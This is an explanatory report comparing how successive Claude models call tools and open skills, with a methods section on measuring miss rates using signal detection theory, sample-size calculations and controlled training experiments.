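Outsiders can only test finished models, but a developer can compare a new model with its predecessor before releasing it. Anthropic publishes some of what it learns this way as advice for programmers moving an application from one Claude model to the next. It seldom gives figures but often says whether the new model calls tools more or less readily. Claude models come in several lines. Haiku is the fastest and cheapest, followed by Sonnet, Opus and the more capable Fable. The number after the name gives the version, so Opus 4.8 succeeds Opus 4.7.

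### Accuracy with large collections of tools

Anthropic's article on tool search gives figures for two versions of Opus working with large collections of tools, first with every definition in the prompt and then with a search function for finding the right tools.

| Model | All definitions in the prompt | With tool search |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 49% | 74% |
| Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% |

With all the tool definitions in the prompt, Opus 4.5 was 30.5 percentage points more accurate than Opus 4. The search function raised Opus 4's accuracy by 25 points without any new training, and the gap shrank to 14.1 points when both models had it. Comparing Opus 4 in the old set-up with Opus 4.5 in the new one would show an improvement of 39.1 points, much of it from the harness.

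These figures measure accuracy, not how often the models searched. A model might fail a task because it did not search, chose the wrong tool, gave the tool a bad argument or misread the result. With tool search, Opus 4 failed 26% of tasks and Opus 4.5 failed 11.9%, so missed searches caused at most those percentages of tasks to fail. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or break down the failures.

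### Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8

Anthropic wrote a skill, *claude-opus-4-5-migration*, for moving code from Opus 4.1 and earlier Sonnet models to Opus 4.5. A listing of the skill includes "tool overtriggering", or needless tool calls, and "code exploration conservatism" among the new model's known differences. This suggests that Opus 4.5 could call some tools too readily and read too little of the code it was working on.

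Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains the needless calls. When older models neglected a tool, developers often added a line such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...". Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to standing instructions, so they may call the tool even when it doesn't help. Anthropic recommends replacing the line with "Use this tool when...".

Anthropic makes a stronger claim about Opus 4.6, that tools earlier models underused "are likely to trigger appropriately now", but gives no measurements to support it. It also says that Opus 4.6 explores more before starting work and sometimes hands a job to a subagent (a second agent that works on part of the task) when a simple text search would be enough. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general readiness to act, which would reduce missed tool calls but increase needless ones.

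Outside tests suggest that Opus 4.6 still often failed to open useful skills. In Codeminer42's five coding sessions, it opened one skill without a reminder. In experiments by Liu, Ji and colleagues, it opened no skill in more than a third of runs, even though only the right skills for the task were installed. Neither test included Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.6 may have improved on it.

According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), the next release, Opus 4.7, calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 and reasons more, which gives better results in many cases. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* describes the same change for people who use Claude in an app. Unless a user asks it to search, Opus 4.7 is more likely than Opus 4.6 to answer from what it already has, without checking the web or a connected service such as Google Drive or Slack. Anthropic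 suggests naming the source in the request. That only works if the user knows where the answer is, so it doesn't help someone who is unaware that a colleague has already written the relevant document.

Fewer tool calls did not necessarily mean that the model more often failed to use a tool when it needed one. Anthropic's launch page for Opus 4.7 quotes Sarah Sachs of Notion, a maker of workplace software, as saying that the model made a third as many tool errors as Opus 4.6 and was the first to pass Notion's "implicit-need tests". Those tests may check whether a model notices that it needs a tool the user hasn't mentioned, which is the ability in question here. But Sachs does not describe them in the quotation, and Anthropic chose the quotation to promote the model.

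Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8*, 2026), six weeks after publishing its advice on Opus 4.7. According to claudekit's summary of the release notes, some users had reported that Opus 4.7 skipped a tool call the task required. Opus 4.8 is less likely to do so and finishes in fewer steps. Yet Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes a tendency to favour reasoning over tool calls, in wording close to Anthropic's earlier description of Opus 4.7.

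Both statements can be true. Suppose 40 of 100 requests need a search. An older model fails to search on 12 of those 40 and searches needlessly on 20 of the other 60, for a total of 48 searches. Its successor fails to search on 6 of the 40 and searches needlessly on 6 of the 60, for a total of 40. The successor misses half as many needed searches while searching less overall. Anthropic has not published the counts that would show whether this happened with Opus 4.8.

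SkillsBench gives some independent support, since Opus 4.8 opened skills more often than Opus 4.7 did in the same harness. But every installed skill was meant for the task, so the test could not show whether Opus 4.8 was also more likely to open irrelevant ones.

### Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1

Sonnet changed in the opposite direction from Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes Sonnet 5 as using tools and checking its own work more readily than Sonnet 4.6. With thinking turned off, Sonnet 5 is less likely to call tools or consider searching, and Anthropic recommends adding an instruction if an application relies on tool calls in that mode.

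Anthropic's advice for Opus 5 is mostly about keeping the model from doing too much. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that it delegates to subagents, which is itself a form of tool call, more readily than earlier models. Opus 4.6 also had a strong tendency to delegate, but Opus 4.7 and 4.8 delegated less by default. Opus 5 also verifies its work without being told to, so an instruction to verify that was written for an earlier model makes it check too much.

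Opus 5 can need fewer tool calls than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* quotes a customer who tested it on difficult financial modelling and found that, on average across effort levels, it was nine percentage points more accurate than Opus 4.8, with a third fewer turns and tool calls. Skipping necessary calls would probably have lowered accuracy, so Opus 5 more likely made fewer needless calls or could do more of the work without tools.

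With thinking turned off, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text in its reply. The harness doesn't recognise the text as a call, so it runs nothing and gives no error message. In a log, this would look as if the model had not tried to use the tool. The malformed edit calls that Ronacher found in Opus 4.8 were easier to notice because they produced an error message. Anthropic says the Opus 5 fault is most common in work that uses tools heavily, such as search.

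At low effort, Fable 5.1 is less likely than Fable 5 to call a search tool and more likely to answer from memory, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*. Anthropic suggests raising the effort setting for the affected requests or instructing the model to search when it only partly recognises a name in a fast-moving field, such as a new AI model. Partial knowledge can make an outdated answer sound authoritative. The agents that ignored the Next.js documentation made a similar mistake by relying on a plausible answer from memory.

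The most recent models still differ in this respect. According to Anthropic's overview of its guides, Haiku 5.5 differs from Haiku 4.5 in search, and Sonnet 5.5 differs from Sonnet 5 in tool use in chat, but the overview does not give the direction of either change. Its entry for Fable 5.2 mentions effort and delegation but not search, so the low-effort problem may remain.

Anthropic also requires some lookups instead of leaving them to the model's judgement. For applications that may receive questions about medicine doses, it provides an instruction telling Claude to take a child's dose of an over-the-counter medicine from the product's label, and to look the label up before answering if it has web search. Anthropic's reason is that a small error can cause real harm to a young child, so the instruction is not evidence that the models often skip this search.

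### How the effort setting changes tool use

Many Claude models have an effort setting, which controls how much they think and act before answering. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 both use tools substantially more at the "high" and "extra high" settings when coding or doing research that requires many searches. Anthropic recommends trying a higher setting when either model uses too few tools. At the low end, Opus 4.8 does strictly what the user asked for. Anthropic expects the effort setting to matter more for Opus 4.8 than for any earlier Opus.

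A low-effort setting could therefore save money and also make a model skip tool calls it needs. The one that Ye and colleagues trained removed some necessary calls, but Anthropic does not say how it trains its own settings, so they may work differently.

The setting makes successive models hard to compare, because the defaults have changed along with the models:

| Model | Default effort | Thinking in the API unless the developer changes it |
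|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | High | Off |
| Opus 4.7 | Extra high in Claude Code | Off |
| Opus 4.8 | High | Off |
| Opus 5 | High | On |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | Always on |
| Sonnet 4.6 | High | Off |
| Sonnet 5 | High | On |
| Fable 5.1 | High | Always on |

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it moved Claude Code users who had never chosen an effort level to "extra high". Opus 4.7 tends to call tools less, though this setting probably makes it call them more. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic returned the default to "high", which, according to its launch post, uses about as many tokens on coding tasks as Opus 4.7's default did. Anthropic also recalibrated the effort levels in that release, which may account for some of the reduction in skipped calls.

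A change in the default effort level can make a better model look worse. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5 runs at high effort by default and Opus 5.5 at medium. To take invented figures, suppose the older model searches on 60% of the questions that need a search at medium effort and 80% at high effort, and the newer model on 65% and 85%. A developer who changed only the model's name would see the rate fall from 80% to 65%, even though the newer model does better at both settings.

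Choosing the same effort setting for both models doesn't fully solve the problem, because Opus 5.5 still tends to think more per turn than Opus 5. Anthropic warns that the same effort level doesn't mean the same amount of thinking in every model. It rates Sonnet 5 at medium effort as about as capable as Sonnet 4.6 at high, and recommends matching the two by how long they think.

Thinking also complicates the comparison between Sonnet models. Switching from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 without changing anything else turns thinking on, and Sonnet 5 calls tools more when it thinks. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the increase in tool calls would remain if both models ran with thinking off.

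Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also reject requests that force a tool call, which Opus 5 accepted, so developers have to explain in the prompt when the tool applies and let the model decide. An application that forced every call to a tool on Opus 5 might start missing some after moving to Opus 5.5, even if the newer model has better judgement.

### Comparisons beyond Anthropic's own statements

Spence's two tests of Claude Code used models from the same generation, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so they don't show progress between generations. His yes-or-no check worked more reliably with Sonnet, but Haiku is the smaller model. Spence also moved from a simulation of Claude Code to the real program and used more prompts. Any of these changes could have produced the difference.

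SkillsBench offers a fairer comparison for two of another company's models, MiniMax M2.7 and the newer M3. M3 opened skills about as often as M2.7 but gained more from having them, so it seems to have become better at using the skills it opened.

In its V3.2 report, DeepSeek measured how many tasks the model completed, and Ronacher compared OpenAI's Codex models on whether their edit calls had the right form. Neither shows whether a newer model overlooks fewer tools. The improvements and regressions in Anthropic's documents are therefore evidence only about Claude, and other companies' models may have changed differently.

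### Possible explanations for an improvement

If a newer model overlooks fewer tools or skills than its predecessor, reinforcement training on agent tasks is one of several possible causes, which lead to different predictions.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Agent tasks in reinforcement training | A jump between copies of one model saved before and after that training, largest on tools like those it practised with |
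| Greater general ability | Better results without tools too, and fewer tasks that need a tool |
| Closer instruction-following | More calls when the prompt asks for them, but little change when it doesn't |
| Skill files in the general training text | Gains on skills but not on ordinary tools, and mostly on well-known public skills |
| Better descriptions | Older models improve as well when they get the new descriptions |
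| A changed harness | The improvement disappears when both models run in the same harness |

Closer instruction-following has the most support in Anthropic's documents. Anthropic says its latest models are "trained for precise instruction following", and it links the needless calls of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to their stronger response to standing instructions. *Model Migration Guide*, a reference for moving code between Claude models, gives the same reason for softening forceful tool instructions on the 4.6 models.

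Opus 4.7 may call tools less than Opus 4.6 because it takes instructions more literally. A request to fix a form, for example, doesn't mention opening a skill. A very literal model might therefore open fewer skills when the prompt doesn't mention them and more when it does. Anthropic doesn't make this connection. Sonnet 5 also interprets prompts literally, yet it calls tools more readily than its predecessor, so literalness can't be the whole explanation unless the effect of Sonnet 5's new thinking default outweighs it.

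Greater general ability is consistent with the customer's report that Opus 5 was more accurate with fewer calls. A more capable model can do more of a calculation or coding task unaided, so there are fewer cases where it needs a tool and fails to use one. But it still has to look up this week's news or the contents of a private folder. This explanation works better for calculators and coding skills than for search, and it doesn't account for the low-effort searches that Fable 5.1 skips when its memory is out of date.

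Better tool descriptions can help without any change to the model. When Anthropic added sample calls to its tool definitions, accuracy in filling in complicated arguments rose from 72% to 90%, though this doesn't measure whether a model decides to call a tool. A developer who rewrites the tool definitions while upgrading to a new model could easily credit the model with the whole gain.

Harness changes particularly complicate comparisons between models in Claude Code, because two Claude models can receive quite different instructions in what looks like the same harness. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) announced the removal of over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for more advanced models. The standard prompt also includes an instruction about delegation for Opus 5, which developers using their own prompts have to write themselves.

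Skill files in the training text probably explain little of what has been reported so far. They would not much affect how models use web search or connectors, and they do not explain why Opus 4.7 calls tools less than Opus 4.6. They might help a model recognise and open skills. But Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and 4.8 only about six weeks apart, so a large change in their general training text is unlikely to have caused the difference on SkillsBench.

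Reinforcement training on agent tasks could account for nearly all of these changes, since it can make calls more or less common depending on the tasks and the reward. But because it could explain either a rise or a fall, neither gives it much support. The reversals between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 look more like a developer adjusting the tasks and the reward than like a steady growth in ability. They are weak evidence for reinforcement training in particular, because supervised examples with fewer calls or a recalibrated effort setting could have the same effect.

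In its guides and release notes, Anthropic credits training with making its models follow instructions more precisely, but it doesn't attribute changes in how often they call tools to reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says it optimised Claude on Anthropic's own tool definitions, but that statement doesn't concern differences between generations. DeepSeek does credit reinforcement training with V3.2's better results on unfamiliar tools, though those results were task scores, not miss rates.

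## How to test whether newer models miss fewer skills

Anthropic's notes on successive Claude models describe changes in how readily the models call tools, but not how often they miss a skill they need. Testing whether newer models miss fewer skills requires only an old model, a new model and a good set of tasks. Whether reinforcement training caused any improvement needs a separate test in which researchers control the training, because two finished models differ in too many other ways.

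### Comparing an old model with a new one

Both models should run in the same version of the same harness, with identical prompts, skills and descriptions. The harness should record which descriptions reached the prompt and start every run with an empty memory, the default that Dong and colleagues chose for SkillBuffBench. Repeating the runs in a second harness would show whether the first favored one model.

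Each model should also run at several effort settings, and the fairest comparison is where the two use similar numbers of tokens.

The testers should write some of the skills after both models have finished training, so that neither can have seen them before.

The test should include some tasks that need no skill. The Agent Skills guide to testing descriptions recommends about 20 prompts per skill, roughly half of which should not trigger the skill. The most useful of these are near misses. For a skill that analyses CSV files (a plain format for tables), a request to load a CSV file into a database is a much better test than a question about the weather.

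### Deciding when a skill was needed

Testers can check whether a task needs a skill by running it with the skill's text in the prompt and again without access to the skill. The task needs the skill if success depends on having it. They can then use separate runs to measure whether the model opens the skill on its own.

*Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 513 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair attempted the same task, but only one had access to skills. Access improved the outcome in 13.5% of pairs, worsened it in 8.4% and had no clear effect in 78.2%. Models with access could still ignore the skills, so the pairs with no clear effect may include misses. Giving the model the skill's text directly removes that problem.

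One run with the skill and one without are also too few. If a model solves a task half the time with or without the skill, a single pair of runs will make the skill look helpful 25% of the time. That falls to about 2% with ten runs each way if the skill counts as helpful only when it adds at least five successes. Tasks with a smaller gap are best left out of both groups and reported separately.

Runs without the skill matter because they show whether the agent needed it. In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) built a controller that uses records of earlier runs with and without a skill to decide whether to load it. The controller loaded skills in 26.3% of 160 test situations, and the agent succeeded in 91.3% of the 160. When a language model made the decision without such records, it loaded skills in 98.8% of situations, and the agent succeeded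 no more often. When the records contained only successes with the skill, the controller loaded skills in almost every situation, because it had no evidence that the agent could have succeeded without them.

Whether a skill is needed also depends on the model. Anthropic advises skill authors to rerun their tests without the skill when a new model comes out, because the model may no longer need it. Cheng and colleagues judged need only from the model's unaided attempts. That works for a calculator, which nearly always gives the right answer, but a skill may not help even when the model fails without it.

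A newer model will probably need skills on fewer tasks, and those will tend to be harder, so its miss rate on them isn't directly comparable with the older model's rate on the tasks where that model needs skills. Testers should report the newer model's rate along with both models' miss rates on the tasks where both need the skill.

### Why both errors have to count

Suppose the old model opens a skill on 55% of the tasks that need one and 5% of those that don't, while the new model does so on 80% and 30%. The miss rate has fallen from 45% to 20%. But if half the tasks need a skill, both models make the right decision 75% of the time.

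Signal detection theory can separate a model's ability to judge when a skill would help from its readiness to open one. The theory assumes that each task produces some amount of evidence that a skill would help, and that the model opens the skill when the evidence passes a threshold. Tasks that need the skill produce more evidence on average than tasks that don't, but the two groups overlap. The theory also assumes that the evidence in each group follows a bell curve with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, measured in units of that spread, is called d-prime, written $d'$.

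Nobody can observe the evidence directly, but the two opening rates are enough to calculate $d'$. The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. If $H$ is the share of needed skills the model opens and $F$ the share of unneeded ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

For the old model this is 0.126 − (−1.645), or about 1.77. For the new one it is 0.842 − (−0.524), or about 1.37. A model that opens skills equally often whether it needs them or not scores zero. The threshold, or criterion, is

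$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr]$$

A positive value means that the model is reluctant to open skills.

| | Opens when needed | Opens when not needed | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 55% | 5% | 1.77 | +0.76 |
| New model | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Old model with a lower threshold | 80% | 18% | 1.77 | +0.04 |

The new model opens skills more readily but is no better at distinguishing tasks that need them from tasks that don't. It may still be the better choice when a missed skill does far more harm than a needless opening. But the last row suggests that adding a reminder to the old model's prompt could have achieved the same miss rate with fewer needless openings, provided the reminder only lowered the threshold for opening skills.

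The apparent fall in $d'$ depends on the assumption of equal spread. If the evidence varied about 1.6 times as much on tasks that need the skill as on tasks that don't, both models could be equally able to tell the two kinds of task apart and differ only in their thresholds. Testing each model with several strengths of reminder would settle this, because testers could then compare the models' curves of $H$ against $F$.

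Real models show the same patterns. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, reach almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) on a test of when to call a tool. Gemma rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi calls it on most examples. The counts published by Cheng and colleagues give a $d'$ on arithmetic of 0.84 for Qwen3-8B, 0.51 for Qwen3-4B and −0.18 for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's value is negative because it used the calculator more often on sums it could reliably do alone than on the others.

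### How many tasks a test needs

In Spence's first test, Sonnet 4.5 opened the right skill on 12 of 22 prompts, or 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 73%. Even his perfect scores of 22 out of 22 are compatible with a true rate of 85%, though the textbook formula would give them an interval of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using that formula for small test sets and reports that bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, also perform poorly.

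To plan a test, the testers first choose the smallest difference worth detecting. If the true opening rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar p$, the number of independent cases for each model is about

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The test needs about 376 cases per model that require a skill to distinguish 55% from 65%, and about 435 more that don't require one to distinguish a needless-opening rate of 5% from 10%. These sample sizes give the test an 80% chance of detecting each difference (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none.

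Detecting a jump from 55% to 80% takes only about 54 cases, but detecting the fall in $d'$ from 1.77 to 1.37 takes roughly 470 cases of each kind. A small test could therefore easily show that the new model misses fewer skills, but it would have little chance of showing that the model's judgement has not improved.

Giving both models the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed to compare them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between the models' scores on each question, because models tend to find the same questions hard and taking the difference cancels out that shared difficulty. Suppose the new model alone opens the skill on 15% of tasks, and the old model alone opens it on 5%. The rates still differ by 10 points, but about 155 tasks are now enough to detect the difference. Pairing would not reduce the number of tasks needed if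 the models' decisions were unrelated.

Running each prompt many times adds less precision than it seems to. If Spence had run his 22 prompts ten times each and Sonnet had opened the skill in 120 of the 220 runs, treating the runs as independent would narrow the confidence interval to 48–61%. But Sonnet's choice seemed to depend mainly on the prompt, so repeats would mostly confirm the first result for the same 22 prompts. In Miller's example, where questions vary evenly in difficulty, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

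Prompts about the same skill aren't fully independent either, because they share a description. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make the standard error three times too small. The remedy is to treat each group as a single unit, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does by resampling whole questions along with all their paraphrases. The paper also compares two samples from the same model, which would be a useful check here because any apparent improvement between them must be noise.

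Agents' scores are particularly noisy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a set of real software bugs and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that, on 500 such tasks, it takes about nine runs per task to detect a gain of two points and about 36 to detect a gain of one point.

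Testing several effort settings in two harnesses increases the chance of a false alarm. Three settings, for example, require six comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 26%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes standard corrections for multiple comparisons.

A proper test therefore takes many runs. Labelling 800 tasks for two models, using ten runs with the skill and ten without for each task, takes 32,000 runs before measuring any misses. If extra effort lets a model manage without some skills, each effort setting also needs its own labels.

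### Testing whether training is the cause

For the second claim, a developer would start several copies of one model from the same checkpoint, a saved version of the model's internal numbers. The checkpoint should already open skills some of the time, since reinforcement learning has little to work with otherwise. The developer would then train the copies on mixes that differ only in how many tasks involve skills and how varied those skills are. For example:

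| Copy | Practice tasks with a skill library | Different skills |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 |
| B | 10% | 20 |
| C | 10% | 500 |
| D | 40% | 20 |
| E | 40% | 500 |

The mixes for B to E should include tasks where the listed skills don't help, or the copies may learn to open a skill every time. Copy A could practise on the same tasks without the library, to keep the subject matter the same.

All copies should use the same amount of computing, because the same number of training steps can take different amounts. When Chen, Lin and colleagues ran reinforcement training with and without a list of skills under the same settings, it took 64 hours with the list and 27 without.

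The developer would then test every copy, along with the starting checkpoint, on skills and harnesses that none of them had practised with. Each mix needs several training runs, because testing one copy on a thousand tasks can measure that copy precisely without showing whether another run on the same mix would have turned out differently.

| Result on unfamiliar skills and harnesses | What it would suggest |
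|---|---|
| B to E miss fewer skills than A without more needless openings, and larger or more varied practice helps more | Practice with skills improves the decision to open them |
| All copies, including A, improve equally over the checkpoint | Reinforcement on agent tasks helps, but practice with skills adds nothing |
| Misses fall and needless openings rise, with no gain in $d'$ | Training mainly lowers the threshold |
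| Copies improve only on skills or harnesses they practised with | They have learned particular skills or formats |
| Supervised training on successful runs, with the same computing, works as well | The examples matter more than the reinforcement |

Only the first two results would be evidence that reinforcement training reduces misses, and the last would weaken that evidence. Even a positive result would show only that training can reduce misses. To show that it did so in a particular release, the developer would have to test saved versions of that model from before and after reinforcement training, and find a change large enough to account for the gap between generations.

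### Published studies that meet part of this standard

The closest study is *SkillGate* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). It gave copies of one 9-billion-parameter checkpoint 100 steps of reinforcement training on the same 491 tasks, some copies with skills and others without. Each test task came with 16 skills, of which one was right for the task and five were misleading. None of the right skills had appeared in training. The table covers 147 tasks from a benchmark that was also not used in training.

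| Version | Opened the right skill | Opened a misleading skill | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 42.9% | 42.2% | 51.7% |
| Reinforcement without skills | 38.1% | 51.0% | 56.5% |
| Reinforcement with skills, outcome reward | 49.7% | 53.7% | 57.8% |
| Reinforcement with skills, separate reward for the choice | 79.6% | 15.0% | 61.2% |

With an outcome reward, the copy trained with skills opened the right skill on 17 more tasks than the copy trained without them, and a misleading one on only four more. This suggests it missed fewer skills, but it solved only two more tasks. On a second set of 70 tasks, each run four times, training with skills raised misleading openings almost as much as correct ones (by 14.6 and 18.9 points). Li, Jiao and colleagues trained each version only once, so these differences could be partly due to chance.

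The supervised phase had already changed the opening rate far more. On that second set, the original Qwen3.5-9B opened a skill in 15% of runs, and the starting checkpoint did so in 95%. Among runs that opened any skill, the share that opened the right one rose only from 38% to 40%. The copy that then practised without skills opened one in only 80% of runs, so training without skills may weaken the habit of opening them.

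Li, Jiao and colleagues attribute the weak effect of outcome reward to how it assigns credit. The tokens that name the chosen skill make up a median of 0.14% of a run. Nearly two in five runs that opened the right skill still received a negative advantage, because the agent did worse afterwards than in other attempts at the task. This makes the signal noisy, but by itself it shouldn't teach the model to avoid the right skill, since task success over many runs still averages 11.2 points higher with that skill. Their remedy, shown in the table's last row, rewards the skill's name directly, but it requires training tasks whose right skill is already known.

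The study used one harness. Because every task had a right skill, the study measures how often models choose the wrong skill, but not how often they open one when the task needs none.

Results from a single checkpoint can mislead. Chen, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on simulated household tasks, once with skills and once without, and tested both versions every five steps. The version with skills was 21.8 points ahead at step 25 but 20.4 points behind at step 40. Its skill calls per task varied between about 1 and 12 without settling, even though the reward included a bonus for each skill that ran without an error.

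*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests each checkpoint on the same tasks with and without skills. But its software puts the skills in the prompt, so the test doesn't measure whether the model chooses to open one.

### What outsiders can do with open models

Anyone can test the first claim on closed models, as long as the older model is still available. Outsiders can test the second claim only on models whose weights are public, by training their own matched copies on a modest scale. SkillGate's 100 training steps, for example, ran on 16 high-end graphics processors.

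They can also compare checkpoints that developers have already released. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models from six families with their post-trained versions on judgements about texts. When the prompt stated how common a category was, the base models mostly gave this too little weight, and in five families the post-trained versions gave it too much. A similar comparison for skills would show how post-training changes $d'$ and the threshold. It would separate the effects of reinforcement from those of supervised examples only if the developer had also released a checkpoint from between the two phases.

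Dong, Hu and colleagues compared 44 open models on simple physical questions, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, the same size and a few months apart, had thresholds for acting on opposite sides of zero, and the later one was much readier to act. The researchers also moved the threshold in four models by shifting the internal activity of a copy of each model towards "yes", then training the original to imitate the copy. All four became readier to act, with no significant change in how well they told the cases apart. On other tests, this mostly raised accuracy for models that had been too reluctant to act and lowered it for those that had been too eager.

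That training shows that a model can be trained to act more or less often while its judgement stays roughly unchanged. It used no outcome reward, so it doesn't show what reinforcement does. The models' thresholds on these physical questions also did not predict their thresholds on a tool-calling test, so a study of skills has to measure the threshold on skills.
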